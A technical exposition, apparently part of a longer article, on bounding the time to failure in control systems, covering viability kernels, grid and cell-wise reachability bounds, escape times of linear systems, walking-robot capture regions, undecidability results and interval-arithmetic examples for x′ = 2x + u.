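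Rounding can also make doomed states look safe. Suppose the braking car moves in time steps of 0.1 s and the grid has one value for the gap every 5 m. At 20 m/s the car covers at most 2 m per step, which rounds to zero, so on the grid it never gets closer to the wall. The program therefore leaves a car at 20 m/s with a gap of 5 m unmarked, even though the real car crashes on the third step.

Liniger and Lygeros guard against this by treating the rounding error as an opponent. After each action, the opponent may shift the next state by any amount up to the largest possible error, and a grid point survives only if the controller can respond to every shift. They prove that from every state around a surviving grid point, some action then leads to a state around another surviving point. But a coarse grid allows large shifts, so the program rejects many viable states.

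### Bounds for whole cells

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) obtains upper and lower bounds at any grid resolution. The method divides the state space into cells and derives bounds that hold for every state in a cell, including those between grid points.

The method needs a number L that limits how fast nearby states move apart. If two states differ by at most r in every variable, then after one step with the same action they differ by at most L·r. A cell that extends r from its centre in every direction ends up inside a box that extends L·r around the point the centre moves to. Every cell that overlaps this box is a possible successor. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, is another way to find such a box. A similar limit on ℓ gives its highest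 and lowest possible values in each cell.

The program then runs the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion twice. The optimistic run uses the highest ℓ in each cell and assumes the system moves to the best possible successor. The pessimistic run uses the lowest ℓ and the worst successor. The true value always lies between the two results. If the pessimistic value of a cell is positive, every state in it is viable. If the optimistic value is zero or negative, every state in it is unviable. The program splits each remaining cell in half along its longest side and repeats both runs until the cells reach a minimum size.

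The optimistic run also gives an upper bound on the time to failure. Tabbara and colleagues prove that if the value of a cell is zero or negative after k rounds, every sequence of actions from every state in the cell leads to failure within k steps, so T(x) ≤ k. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, because the system might survive longer under an untested action. The pessimistic run gives a lower bound by the same reasoning, although Tabbara and colleagues do not state this. If the value of a cell is still positive after k rounds, the system can survive k steps from any state in it, so T(x) > k.

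#### A time from a discounted value

Tabbara and colleagues derive another time bound for tasks where the system must reach a target without failing on the way. Let r(x) be positive only inside the target. The score of a run at time t is the smaller of γ^t·r(x_t) and the lowest value of γ^s·ℓ(x_s) over all times s up to t. The value of a state is the highest score over all policies and times.

Suppose that the optimistic bound B on this value is negative. Then no run can ever score more than B. But γ^t·r(x_t) shrinks towards zero as time passes and eventually rises above B, so from then on the low score must come from ℓ. At some time t, γ^t·ℓ(x_t) must therefore be B or lower, which means that the system has failed. If ℓ_min is the lowest value that ℓ can take anywhere, it follows that

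t ≤ ln(B/ℓ_min)/ln γ,

rounded down to a whole number. This holds for every policy, so it is an upper bound on T(x). With γ = 0.96 and ℓ_min = −1.3, the bound is 23 steps for B = −0.5 and 119 steps for B = −0.01. It grows without limit as B approaches zero, so it is weakest near the boundary of the states from which the system can reach the target safely.

When there is no target, discounting gives every viable state a value of zero, because it shrinks even a large safety margin toward zero over time. A positive lower bound can therefore never certify that a state is viable. For pure avoidance, Tabbara and colleagues instead set γ = 1 and take the time bound from the number of rounds.

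#### How far the cells reach

One example is a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer left, right or straight ahead. It must stay inside a square and avoid a round obstacle in the middle. With 1,728,000 cells and steps of 0.3 s, the avoidance computation finished after 89 rounds. It certified 973,616 cells as safe and 464,032 as doomed, and left 17% undecided. In every doomed cell, T(x) is therefore at most 89 steps, or 27 seconds. As a check, the researchers took nine states from each doomed cell and simulated every sequence of steering actions. Every sequence led to failure within the time bound for its cell.

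This doesn't prove that T_f is at most 89. The undecided cells may also contain doomed states, and these could last the longest because they lie along the edge of the kernel. Splitting the cells thins the undecided zone but may never remove it, and for some kinds of system no algorithm can decide every state.

Memory sets another limit. The following results are for tasks with a target, on a laptop with 18 GB of memory.

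| System | State variables | Share of state space classified | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft avoiding a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Point mass moving in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s |

The computation for the bicycle model ran out of memory during the ninth round of splitting, so the table shows the result after the eighth. Twelve years after Kaynama and Oishi's warning, problems with five variables were still difficult for a method with guarantees on an ordinary computer.

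### Learned values

Neural networks can handle many more variables than a grid can because they learn the safety value from sampled runs. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained networks for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. Given the robot's current state, the network predicts the worst safety signal the robot will encounter later, for example how close it will come to falling over.

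An established training method compares the prediction for each state with the prediction one step later, and uses a discount factor to make the learning converge. Each update therefore carries information about a fall back only one step, so the network learns slowly about failures many steps ahead. Chen and colleagues instead use the worst signal over a random number of future steps. This number averages 100 before they cap it at the length of the recorded run.

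In simulation, the network wrongly classified 0.2% of the unsafe states as safe when the robot walked on flat ground, and about 6% on rough ground or when the robot had to avoid moving obstacles. The one-step method missed 49% to 60% of the unsafe states. On the real robot, the network missed 20% of them when people pushed the robot and 31% when they threw balls at it.

Those error rates are averages over the test states, whereas a cell-wise bound holds for every state in the cell. For any particular state, the network's value may be too high or too low by an unknown amount, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on T(x). The test labels are also estimates, because the researchers assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a run would stay safe forever. Tabbara and colleagues mention that one could recover part of the guarantee by training a network first and then certifying the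 neighbourhood of each state of interest separately.

The network also predicts what happens under a given controller, not the best possible one. An observed fall therefore gives at most a lower bound on T(x), even when the prediction is perfect.

In the pushing test on the real robot, an average look-ahead of two steps missed slightly fewer unsafe states than one of 100 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noisy sensors, which make the distant future hard to predict. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time to failure, so the designer has to estimate that time before training starts.

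## Linear systems and walking robots: times to failure that are huge or unbounded

The satellite's grid has a finite T_f only because it has finitely many points. In a continuous system, T_f may be enormous or may not exist. It can be enormous even in a linear system with no controller.

In a linear system, the state x is a list of n numbers, and the next state is x′ = Ax for a fixed matrix A. There are no actions to choose, so T(x) is the first step at which the state is outside a permitted set K. If every trajectory that starts in K eventually leaves, the viability kernel is empty and T_f is the longest time any of them takes to leave, which mathematicians call the escape time.

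If K is compact, meaning closed and bounded, the escape time is finite. Suppose the system starts at x in K and is outside K after t steps. Because K is closed, the system is then some distance from K, so it would also be outside at step t if it started close enough to x. Every state in K therefore has a small neighbourhood whose states all leave K by some fixed step. Because K is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the latest of their steps bounds the escape time for all of K.

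This argument gives no number. D'Costa, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Escape Time of a Linear Dynamical System over a Compact Semialgebraic Set*, found a bound that depends only on the length of the system's description. They assume that polynomial equations and inequalities define K, with degree at most d. If the coefficients and the entries of A take at most τ bits to write down, the escape time is at most

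2^((dτ)^(n^c))

for some constant c. The bound is exponential in d and τ and doubly exponential in the number of variables n. The theorem doesn't specify c, so a designer cannot use it to calculate a penalty.

Even a system with one variable can take a long time to escape. Let K be the interval from 1 to 2, and let x′ = (1 + 2^(−20))x. From x = 1, the state grows by about a millionth per step and passes 2 at step 726,818. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for that delay would have more than 3,000 digits. The growth factor is a ratio of two 21-bit integers. If 2^(−40) replaces 2^(−20), the integers have 41 bits and the escape takes about 762 billion steps.

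### Extra variables and a shrinking hole

D'Costa and colleagues also show that the doubly exponential growth is unavoidable. In their example, a point moves about 53.13° around a circle of radius 1 at each step. No number of these steps adds up to a whole number of full circles, so the point eventually comes arbitrarily close to every place on the circle. K is the circle with a small hole of radius h, and the point escapes when it lands in the hole.

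The first N positions of the point divide the circle into N arcs, at least one of which has length 2π/N or more. If the hole fits inside that arc, some rotation of the starting position makes all N positions miss the hole. The starting point that takes longest to reach the hole therefore needs at least about π/h steps.

The system's other variables never change and serve only to define a tiny hole with a short description. In the simplest version, the first variable equals 1/2, each later variable is the square of the one before, and h² equals the last variable.

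| Constant variables | Hole radius h | Longest escape takes at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 50 steps |
| 5 | 1/256 | 804 steps |
| 6 | 1/65,536 | 205,887 steps |
| 7 | 2^(−32) | 13.5 billion steps |

The published example gives an escape time with twice the correct exponent because it uses the squared radius as the radius, but the growth is doubly exponential either way.

### Rotating, growing and shrinking

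The proof of the upper bound splits the state into components that only rotate and components that grow or shrink.

If no component merely rotates, K cannot contain the zero state, because a system starting there would never leave K. K therefore lies between a minimum and a maximum distance from zero. Earlier theorems give explicit bounds on both distances and on the minimum amount by which each growth factor differs from 1. A component that grows by a factor λ per step takes ln(S/s)/ln λ steps to grow from size s to size S, so these bounds give a deadline for leaving K. A similar calculation covers components that shrink towards zero.

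If every component rotates, the state behaves like the point on the circle. It comes arbitrarily close to every point of some closed set, part of which lies at least a certain distance outside K. Results from number theory give an upper bound on how long the state takes to get close enough to that part to be outside K.

The difficult case combines both kinds of motion. A growing component may start arbitrarily close to zero, so its growth alone gives no time limit that holds for every starting state. D'Costa and colleagues choose a small threshold ε. While all growing and shrinking components are below ε, the state moves almost as if it only rotated, and the rotation carries it out of K within a limited number of steps. Once one component exceeds ε, the state either leaves K or drops back below the threshold, also within a limited number of steps. The state can cross the threshold at most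 n³ − n² times, so the total time is at most n³ times the larger of the two limits.

This result depends on K being compact. For example, under x′ = 2x on the interval (0, 1], every state leaves, but a state that starts at 2^(−k) takes k + 1 steps, so no deadline holds for all of them. Adding 0 would make the interval compact, but 0 never leaves. *How Fast Can You Escape a Compact Polytope?* (2020), by four of the same five researchers, makes the same point about continuous-time systems, whose escape time from a flat-sided region may have no upper limit if the region is unbounded or not closed.

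The 2020 paper also found that deciding whether every trajectory leaves a compact polytope can be easier than deciding whether a given one does. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the question about every trajectory, but its authors knew of no algorithm for a single given trajectory.

### A controlled system without a finite bound

With a controller, states that never leave can lie right next to states that must. Let the state be a single number with

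x′ = 2x + u,

where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1 and the system fails when |x| reaches 8. If |x| ≤ 1, choosing u = −x keeps the state where it is for ever, so all these states are viable.

From x = 1 + δ, the best choice is u = −1, which leads to 1 + 2δ. Any other choice leads further out, and a state further out never lasts longer. The excess over 1 therefore at least doubles at every step, and the system fails when the excess reaches 7. The same holds on the negative side, so the viability kernel is |x| ≤ 1. The time to failure from 1 + δ is log₂(7/δ), rounded up.

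| Excess δ over the edge of the kernel | Time to failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 steps |
| 0.1 | 7 steps |
| 0.001 | 13 steps |
| 10^(−6) | 23 steps |
| 10^(−9) | 33 steps |

As δ shrinks, the time to failure grows without limit, so T_f does not exist. The compactness argument fails because the unviable states come arbitrarily close to 1, which is viable. Each unviable state has a neighbourhood where failure occurs by a common time from every state. But these times increase as the states approach 1, and no finite number of these neighbourhoods covers all the unviable states.

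Without a bound on the time to failure, the penalty method also fails. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty for failing is 1,000, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends outside the kernel before failing, and nothing otherwise. An agent at x = 1 can stay there and receive nothing, or it can leave the kernel by a tiny amount, collect rewards for a long time and then incur a heavily discounted penalty. Leaving is better if x exceeds 1 by less than about 8 × 10^(−13), because failure is then at least 44 steps away. A larger penalty only lowers this threshold, so no finite penalty is enough to keep the agent in the kernel.

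The problem is less severe on a computer, because the usual 64-bit floating-point format has no number between 1 and 1 + 2^(−52). The longest delay is therefore 55 steps, and a penalty of about 3,300 removes the incentive.

### The conflict with Lipschitz dynamics

Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a finite T_f conflicts with Lipschitz dynamics, which engineers commonly assume. In discrete time, Lipschitz dynamics means that one step under the same action multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, a condition that Tabbara and colleagues also need.

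A short calculation shows the source of the conflict. Suppose a viable state on the edge of the kernel has a safe path that always stays at least a distance m from the failure set, and an unviable state lies a distance δ from that viable state. If both receive the same actions, they are at most L^t·δ apart after t steps, so the unviable state cannot have failed while L^t·δ is less than m. Its time to failure is therefore at least ln(m/δ)/ln L, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. For x′ = 2x + u, L is 2 and m is 7, and the formula gives the exact time to failure before rounding.

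This problem doesn't arise for the robot on the shelf because its motion changes abruptly at the ledge. Once it goes over, it falls at full speed, no matter how close to the ledge it is.

Massiani and colleagues overstate the conflict, though, when they write that a finite T_f requires non-Lipschitz dynamics. The calculation needs a positive margin m, and some systems have none. If the braking car can also reverse, its speed can pass smoothly through zero, and its dynamics are Lipschitz. It still crashes within 2.5 s from any unviable state with a speed of up to 20 m/s. A car on the edge of the kernel stops exactly at the wall, so m is zero, and a car that starts just outside the kernel has no margin to drift across before it crashes.

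Where the conflict does arise, Massiani and colleagues attribute it to the model. Control normally keeps the system well inside the kernel, so a Lipschitz model can be accurate enough for control and still predict delays that nobody observes near the kernel's edge. Their main example is a model of walking.

### Capture regions

The linear inverted pendulum model reduces a walking robot to a point mass that moves at constant height on a massless leg. The capture point is the place on the ground where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. Let c be the distance from the current foot to the capture point. While the foot stays in place, c grows exponentially. During the shortest time in which the robot can take a step, it grows by some factor a. The step then moves the foot up to a maximum length ℓ towards the capture point. After the fastest and longest possible step,

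c′ = a·c − ℓ.

With a = 2 and ℓ = 1, this is the system x′ = 2x + u with u = −1.

The robot can stop once c is zero. One step achieves this from c = ℓ/a. Working backwards in the same way, N steps are enough for any c up to

ℓ·(1/a + 1/a² + … + 1/a^N).

The N-step capture region is the set of places from which the robot can stop in this way. As N grows, its border approaches ℓ/(a − 1). Beyond this limit, the excess grows by a factor of at least a with every step, so the robot must eventually fall.

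Massiani and colleagues describe the viability kernel as strictly larger than the infinite-step capture region, because some robots can keep walking but cannot stop. *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (2017) treats the two as equivalent for this model, where they differ only for a robot exactly at the limit, which can walk forever but cannot stop. The 2017 paper also points out that a controller can use the limit to guarantee that the robot doesn't fall, without planning several steps ahead. Once the kernel is available, the controller no longer needs T_f.

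### Are two steps enough?

In this model, a robot slightly beyond the limit can take any number of steps before it falls. Massiani and colleagues reply that personal experience contradicts this. They add that in numerical studies of this and similar models, a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps.

According to the formula for the capture regions, N steps cover a fraction 1 − 1/a^N of the distance to the limit. For a mass 1 m above the ground, the fractions are as follows.

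| Shortest step time | Growth factor a | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 2.0 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 0.30 s | 2.6 | 61% | 85% | 94% |
| 0.50 s | 4.8 | 79% | 96% | 99% |

Two steps cover most of the distance but never all of it, so "always" is too strong for this model.

The studies that Massiani and colleagues cite are also more cautious. *Two steps is enough* (Zaytsev, Hasaneini and Ruina, 2015) found that two steps are enough to reach a target speed "for most target speeds and initial velocities", if the actuators are realistically strong. *The Boundaries of Walking Stability* (2018) reports that two steps are usually enough in two simple models, and says only that this is "possibly" true of real bipeds. *Controllability and viability* (Zaytsev and Ruina, 2013) has the strongest version of the result, for a pendulum model in which the robot can also push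 off with its rear leg. With a minimum step time, two steps were enough to reach the target from every state from which it could be reached. Without that minimum, a small set of states needed three or more steps.

Even an exact two-step result would not give T_f. It describes how quickly a robot that can still be saved is able to stop, whereas T_f depends on how long a doomed robot can stay up. Zaytsev and Ruina define V_n as the set of states from which the robot can take n steps without falling, which is the set K_n of the backward recursion with time counted in footsteps. These sets would determine T_f in footsteps. If V_2 contained only viable states, for example, no doomed robot could complete two more steps. But their two-step finding is about reaching a target speed, not about V_2.

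*Beyond Basins of Attraction* provides more relevant evidence from two models of running on springy legs. In these models, nearly every combination of state and landing angle that avoided an immediate fall was viable, so a doomed runner almost always falls on the next step. Like the satellite's marks, this result holds only for a grid.

The pendulum model itself gives a better reason to expect quick falls. Even with the best footsteps, the excess over the limit grows by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 every √(z/g) seconds, where z is the height of the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For z = 1 m, this time is 0.32 s, regardless of the step length. If we count the robot as fallen once the excess reaches 0.5 m, a fall that starts with an excess of 1 mm takes about 2 s, and each tenfold reduction in the starting excess adds 0.74 s. To stay up for 10 s, the robot would have to start within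 about 10^(−14) m of the limit, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus, and place its feet with similar precision. The time to fall therefore has no upper limit in the model, but no real robot is precise enough to make it long.

### Ignoring a thin layer

The usual solution is to exclude unviable states within some small distance of the kernel and calculate T_f for the rest. For x′ = 2x + u, excluding those less than 0.001 from the kernel gives a bound of 13 steps. Making the excluded layer a thousand times thinner raises the bound only to 23.

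Other systems can have much larger bounds. For x′ = x + x² with failure at x = 1, the state 0 is viable and states just above it drift away very slowly. A layer of 0.001 gives a bound of about 1,000 steps, and one of 10^(−6) gives about a million.

The designer gets a finite bound but gives up the guarantee inside the layer. For x′ = 2x + u, an excess of 0.0005 leads to failure after 14 steps, so a planner that looks 13 steps ahead misses the failure, just as the 15-step planner missed the braking car's crash.

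Maximising reward can lead an agent into such states, even though random actions rarely do. An agent at x = 1 that picks u at random has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing in the 0.001 layer. But with the earlier reward for being outside the kernel, the penalty formula for T_f = 13 gives about 35. At this penalty, the agent still gains by leaving the kernel with an excess of 0.0004, which is within the layer that the designer ignored. An actuator with an error of 0.01 would rarely hit such a thin layer, so the remedy is more convincing for imprecise hardware than for an exact simulation.

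The layer also remains when there are disturbances. If an opponent can add up to 0.1 to the state at every step, the controller can guarantee safety only for |x| ≤ 0.9. With the best control and the worst disturbance, the excess over 0.9 doubles just as the excess over 1 did without disturbances.

Massiani and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, for example by adding jumps to the continuous motion. In one such model, any state that leaves the kernel would immediately jump to an excess of at least 0.001. This gives a finite bound, but only for the modified model. Someone still has to show that the real system never lingers at a smaller excess.

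Sometimes the physical system determines the thickness of the layer, so an engineer could measure it instead of guessing. Massiani and colleagues cite a study of honeybees, which slow down as they approach a surface so that touchdown would theoretically take forever. The bees land anyway because their extended legs reach the surface while their bodies are still above it.

### No algorithm for every system

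The theorem for linear systems gives a way to compute a deadline from a description of the system, but no similar method can exist for systems in general. Hybrid automata, which combine continuous variables with switches between modes, show why. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that no algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a given set of states. This holds even when all the continuous variables are clocks except for one stopwatch, which can pause.

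Their proof shows how such an automaton can imitate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. The automaton reaches a particular state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. If that state is the failure set and an algorithm could calculate a deadline by which the automaton must fail if it ever fails, we could decide whether the program halts by running it for the corresponding number of steps, because a program still running after that would never halt. So no algorithm can calculate such a deadline for every hybrid automaton.

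Henzinger and colleagues also identify a class of automata for which an algorithm exists. In each mode, every variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval. The automaton never compares variables with different rates, and it resets a variable whenever the variable's interval changes. Dropping either of these two restrictions makes the general problem undecidable. Physical systems often violate the second. In one of their illustrations, a water tank's level falls by 2 to 4 cm/s or rises by 1 to 3 cm/s, depending on a valve. The level of a real tank doesn't reset when someone turns the valve.

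Even a single step can be hard to check for a neural network, because deciding whether the network's output can reach a given value is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known, such as 3-SAT. This problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of m clauses, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "A is true" or "B is false".

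A small network can represent a 3-SAT problem with m clauses. It has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. For each clause, it adds the values of the three conditions, using x if the variable must be true and 1 − x if it must be false, and caps the sum at 1. It then adds the results for all clauses and subtracts the smaller of x and 1 − x for every input. Neurons that output max(0, z), a common type, can carry out all these operations. The output reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so the inputs are a solution. If a controller failed whenever this output reached m, checking one step of its behaviour would mean solving 3-SAT.

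NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time method works for every network unless P = NP. It does not determine how long the check takes for a particular network or how hard it is to find a looser bound.

Verification tools therefore often give only one-sided answers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites the undecidability result and does not try to compute the exact set of doomed states. ReachECO, the paper's program, collects only states for which it has proved that no available action avoids failure, so its set lies inside the true one. If it cannot find a safe continuation or prove that a repaired controller is safe, it returns "unknown".

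## One unstable system in interval arithmetic: bounds from above and below

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers, and each result is a range certain to contain the true value. An engineer can use it to prove, with little computation, that every state in a region fails by a certain step, or that every state survives until a certain step. These one-sided bounds are useful because the direction of their error is known. The system x′ = 2x + u is a good test case because its exact times to failure are available for comparison. The controller chooses u between −1 and 1, the system fails when |x| reaches 8, and the viability kernel is |x| ≤ 1.

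### Calculating with intervals

Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin (2007), in *Inner and Outer Approximation of Capture Basin Using Interval Analysis*, date interval analysis to the 1960s, when its purpose was to get rigorous results from computers with limited precision. The rules for adding and subtracting are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The computer rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so the interval still contains the true value despite rounding errors.

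A box is a product of intervals, one for each state variable. For example, all states with a gap of 20 to 21 m and a speed of 19 to 20 m/s form a box. An inclusion function for f takes a box and returns a box that contains f(x) for every x in the input box. The simplest way to build one is to replace every number in the formula for f with an interval. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, also use a property they call convergence, which means that the output box shrinks to a point whenever the input box does.

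For x between 1.4 and 1.6 and u between −1 and 1, the formula 2x + u gives

2·[1.4, 1.6] + [−1, 1] = [2.8, 3.2] + [−1, 1] = [1.8, 4.2].

This is exactly the set of states that the system can reach in one step. In general, the output box also contains states that the system cannot reach.

Like a bound for one of the cells of Tabbara and colleagues, a proof about a box holds for every state inside it.

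### An upper bound: push forward every possibility

To find an upper bound on T(x), the program starts with a box and calculates all the states that any action could lead to. It discards the failed states and repeats the calculation with the rest. When no states are left, every choice of actions has led to failure. From the box [1.4, 1.6], this takes five steps.

| Step | Reachable under all actions | Left after discarding failures |
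|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1.8, 4.2] | [1.8, 4.2] |
| 2 | [2.6, 9.4] | [2.6, 8) |
| 3 | [4.2, 17) | [4.2, 8) |
| 4 | [7.4, 17) | [7.4, 8) |
| 5 | [13.8, 17) | nothing |

The round bracket means that 8 is excluded, so by its definition T(x) is at most 5 for every state between 1.4 and 1.6. The intervals may be too large, but they must never leave out a state that is still safe.

Söntges and Althoff, in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, use the same test for cars. Their boxes have four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. Their model limits only the car's acceleration in each direction, to 9 m/s² in their example. A real car is more limited than this, so it cannot avoid a crash that the model cannot avoid.

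Discarding the failed part is harder here than on a line, because cutting an obstacle out of a box usually leaves a shape that is not a box. The program divides a colliding box into four, then divides the pieces again where necessary. It discards a piece if the obstacle covers it completely, or if the piece touches the obstacle and its diagonal is shorter than the car's radius. In the second case, a car centred anywhere in the piece would hit the obstacle. When there are more than 200 boxes, the program merges them into fewer, larger ones, which are less accurate but still contain every reachable state.

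In one simulation, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly while another approached in the opposite lane. After 20 steps of 0.15 s, the only boxes of states left corresponded to braking. This proved that swerving would not work, but braking might fail too, because the boxes may have contained states that the car could not reach.

In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff adapt the test to the time to react, the latest moment at which the car can leave its current path and still escape. Their program picks a moment on the path and calculates which states the car could reach from there by the end of a three-second horizon. If there are none, that moment and all later ones are too late, so the program can find the earliest moment that is too late by repeatedly halving the search interval.

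For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, the upper bound on the time to react was 0.8 s. A separate trajectory planner found an escape that started at 0.7 s. With time steps of 0.01 s instead of 0.1 s, the upper bound was 0.79 s and the escape started at 0.72 s, so the time to react in this model lies between these two values.

*Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as finding the first time the reachable set is empty. That time would be an upper bound on T(x), not on the time to react.

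### A lower bound: follow one plan

For a lower bound, the program fixes a sequence of actions and counts how many steps the whole box stays safe. It discards nothing, because a single failed state means that the plan does not work for the whole box. With u = −1 at every step, the box [1.4, 1.6] moves as follows:

[1.8, 2.2], [2.6, 3.4], [4.2, 5.8], [7.4, 10.6].

The box is safe for three steps and partly failed at the fourth. Every state x in it can therefore survive three steps. The definition of T(x) requires only one successful plan, so T(x) ≥ 4.

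Any plan gives a valid lower bound, but a poor plan gives a low one. With u = 0, the same box is safe for only two steps, so the bound is T(x) ≥ 3.

Together, the two procedures prove that T(x) is 4 or 5 throughout the box. The exact value is 5 at 1.4 and 4 at 1.6, so no bounds for the whole box could be tighter. T(x) changes from 5 to 4 at x = 1.4375. If the program splits the box in the middle, the upper-bound procedure finishes in four steps for [1.5, 1.6], so T(x) = 4 there. The half that contains 1.4375 still has bounds of 4 and 5.

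A fixed plan works badly for a large box whose states need different actions. Every state in [−1, 1] is viable, but the width of the box doubles at each step under any plan. The width is 4 after one step, 8 after two and 16 after three, and by then at least one end must have failed. The best lower bound for the whole box is therefore T(x) ≥ 3, although the true time is infinite. A better bound requires the controller to choose its action according to the state.

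### Covering the whole region with boxes

To cover all states between −8 and 8, the program divides the region into boxes and lists the doomed ones in rounds, as the satellite program did with grid points. In each round, it adds every box from which all actions lead to failure or into boxes already listed.

With boxes of width 0.5, the first round marks all the boxes from 4.5 upwards as doomed. The second extends this down to 3, the third to 2 and the fourth to 1.5. The fifth round adds no more boxes. The same happens on the negative side.

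Ye and colleagues use this kind of test to find states outside the largest controlled invariant set, which is the viability kernel. They don't convert the rounds into times, but it follows from the definitions that every state in a box added to the list in round n fails within n steps, as with the satellite's marks. All states from 1.5 upwards therefore fail within four steps.

To find the viable boxes, the program starts with all the boxes and repeatedly removes any box for which it finds no single action that keeps the whole box inside the remaining ones. When it can remove no more, the remaining boxes form a controlled invariant set, which in the example consists of the boxes between −1 and 1. The action u = −1 moves every box between 0 and 1 into the interval between −1 and 1, and u = +1 does the same for the boxes between −1 and 0. Because the controller can choose a new action at each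 step based on the current box, it can keep the system safe forever, which no fixed plan could do for the whole interval.

On the positive side, the box [1, 1.5] stays undecided because it contains the viable state 1 and many unviable ones, so neither proof can succeed for the whole box. The table gives the results for smaller boxes.

| Box width | Undecided box above the kernel | Upper bound on T(x) in the doomed boxes |
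|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [1, 1.5] | 4 steps |
| 0.25 | [1, 1.25] | 5 steps |
| 0.125 | [1, 1.125] | 6 steps |
| 0.0625 | [1, 1.0625] | 7 steps |
| 2^(−10), about 0.001 | [1, 1.001] | 13 steps |

Each halving of the width adds one step to the bound, because the lowest doomed box then starts half as far from the kernel and that distance only doubles at each step under the best action. The undecided region shrinks towards zero, but the bound grows without limit because this system has no finite T_f.

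#### Splitting only where necessary

Most of the region does not need small boxes, so the program in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) splits only the boxes it has not yet classified. For each of these, it picks an action at random and holds it for a fixed time. If the whole box stays within the permitted region and ends up among boxes known to be viable, the box is viable too. To show that a box is doomed, the program must consider all actions together. If neither test succeeds, it splits the box and tries again.

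The test case is a car on a hilly track with a cliff at each end. The engine is too weak to hold the car still on some slopes. The program first took 10 seconds to find small viable regions around the tops and bottoms of the hills, where the car can stand still. Although the system has only two variables, position and speed, the program then needed 1 hour and 23 minutes to extend these regions and find the doomed boxes, and a band of boxes remained undecided.

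Ye and colleagues replace the random choice of action with a systematic search. As the action changes, the edges of the box of possible next states move continuously, so whether the box fits inside the remaining boxes can change only when one of its edges crosses one of theirs. The program therefore needs to test only one action between each pair of neighbouring crossings. With two or more action variables, the crossings divide the space of actions into regions, and the program tests one action from each.

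Two examples use neural networks to model the motion. In the first, a lane-keeping problem with two state variables, the search for viable boxes took at most 3.8 seconds on a graphics processor. In the second, a vehicle moving through a turbulent flow, the search took 245 seconds with a smallest box width of 2π/2048 and 2,056 seconds with half that width. The undecided region shrank with each refinement.

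Splitting only the undecided boxes saves a lot of work in one dimension, where the edge of the kernel consists of two points. In two dimensions the edge is usually a curve, and halving the box width roughly doubles the number of boxes needed to cover it. With six variables, each halving multiplies that number by about 32.

### Why intervals become too large

The intervals for 2x + u were exact because x appears only once in the formula. Written as 3x − x + u, the system is the same, but interval arithmetic gives a different result. For the box [1.4, 1.6], it calculates

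[4.2, 4.8] − [1.4, 1.6] + [−1, 1] = [1.6, 4.4]

instead of [1.8, 4.2]. The lower end of 1.6 would require x to be 1.4 in the first term and 1.6 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not register that both terms contain the same x, which is known as the dependency problem.

In the next step, the box grows to [−0.6, 8) after the program discards the failures. It now contains viable states, so the procedure can never finish with an empty set and gives no upper bound. Overly large intervals raise the upper bound or prevent the program from finding one, and they lower the lower bound, but they don't make either bound false.

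With several variables, a box can become too large even if each variable appears only once in each formula. Suppose the state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45° around the origin. The square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] becomes a diamond whose corners are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. The smallest box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the program starts the next step from this box, the width grows by another factor of √2. After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses this rotation to show that the excess can grow exponentially.

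This growth is called the wrapping effect. If the system failed when either variable reached 10, the box would be safe for six steps and too large at the seventh, so the lower-bound procedure would give T(x) ≥ 7. But the rotating square itself stays within about 1.41 of the centre, so it never fails. Smaller steps make the problem worse. A full turn in 360 steps of 1° enlarges the box about 480-fold, because each step draws a new box around a slightly tilted one.

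Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, shows how this happens for linear systems x′ = Ax + b. The width of the box changes according to |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, rather than A itself. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so effects that cancel in the real system accumulate in the intervals.

Revol's example is a digital filter that calculates each new value as 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input. Its simulated values settle around 14. The corresponding interval was 117 wide after 10 steps and more than 300,000 wide after 20. In the long run, differences between two runs of the filter shrink by about 5% per step, while the interval's width more than doubles each step.

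### Ways to keep the boxes small

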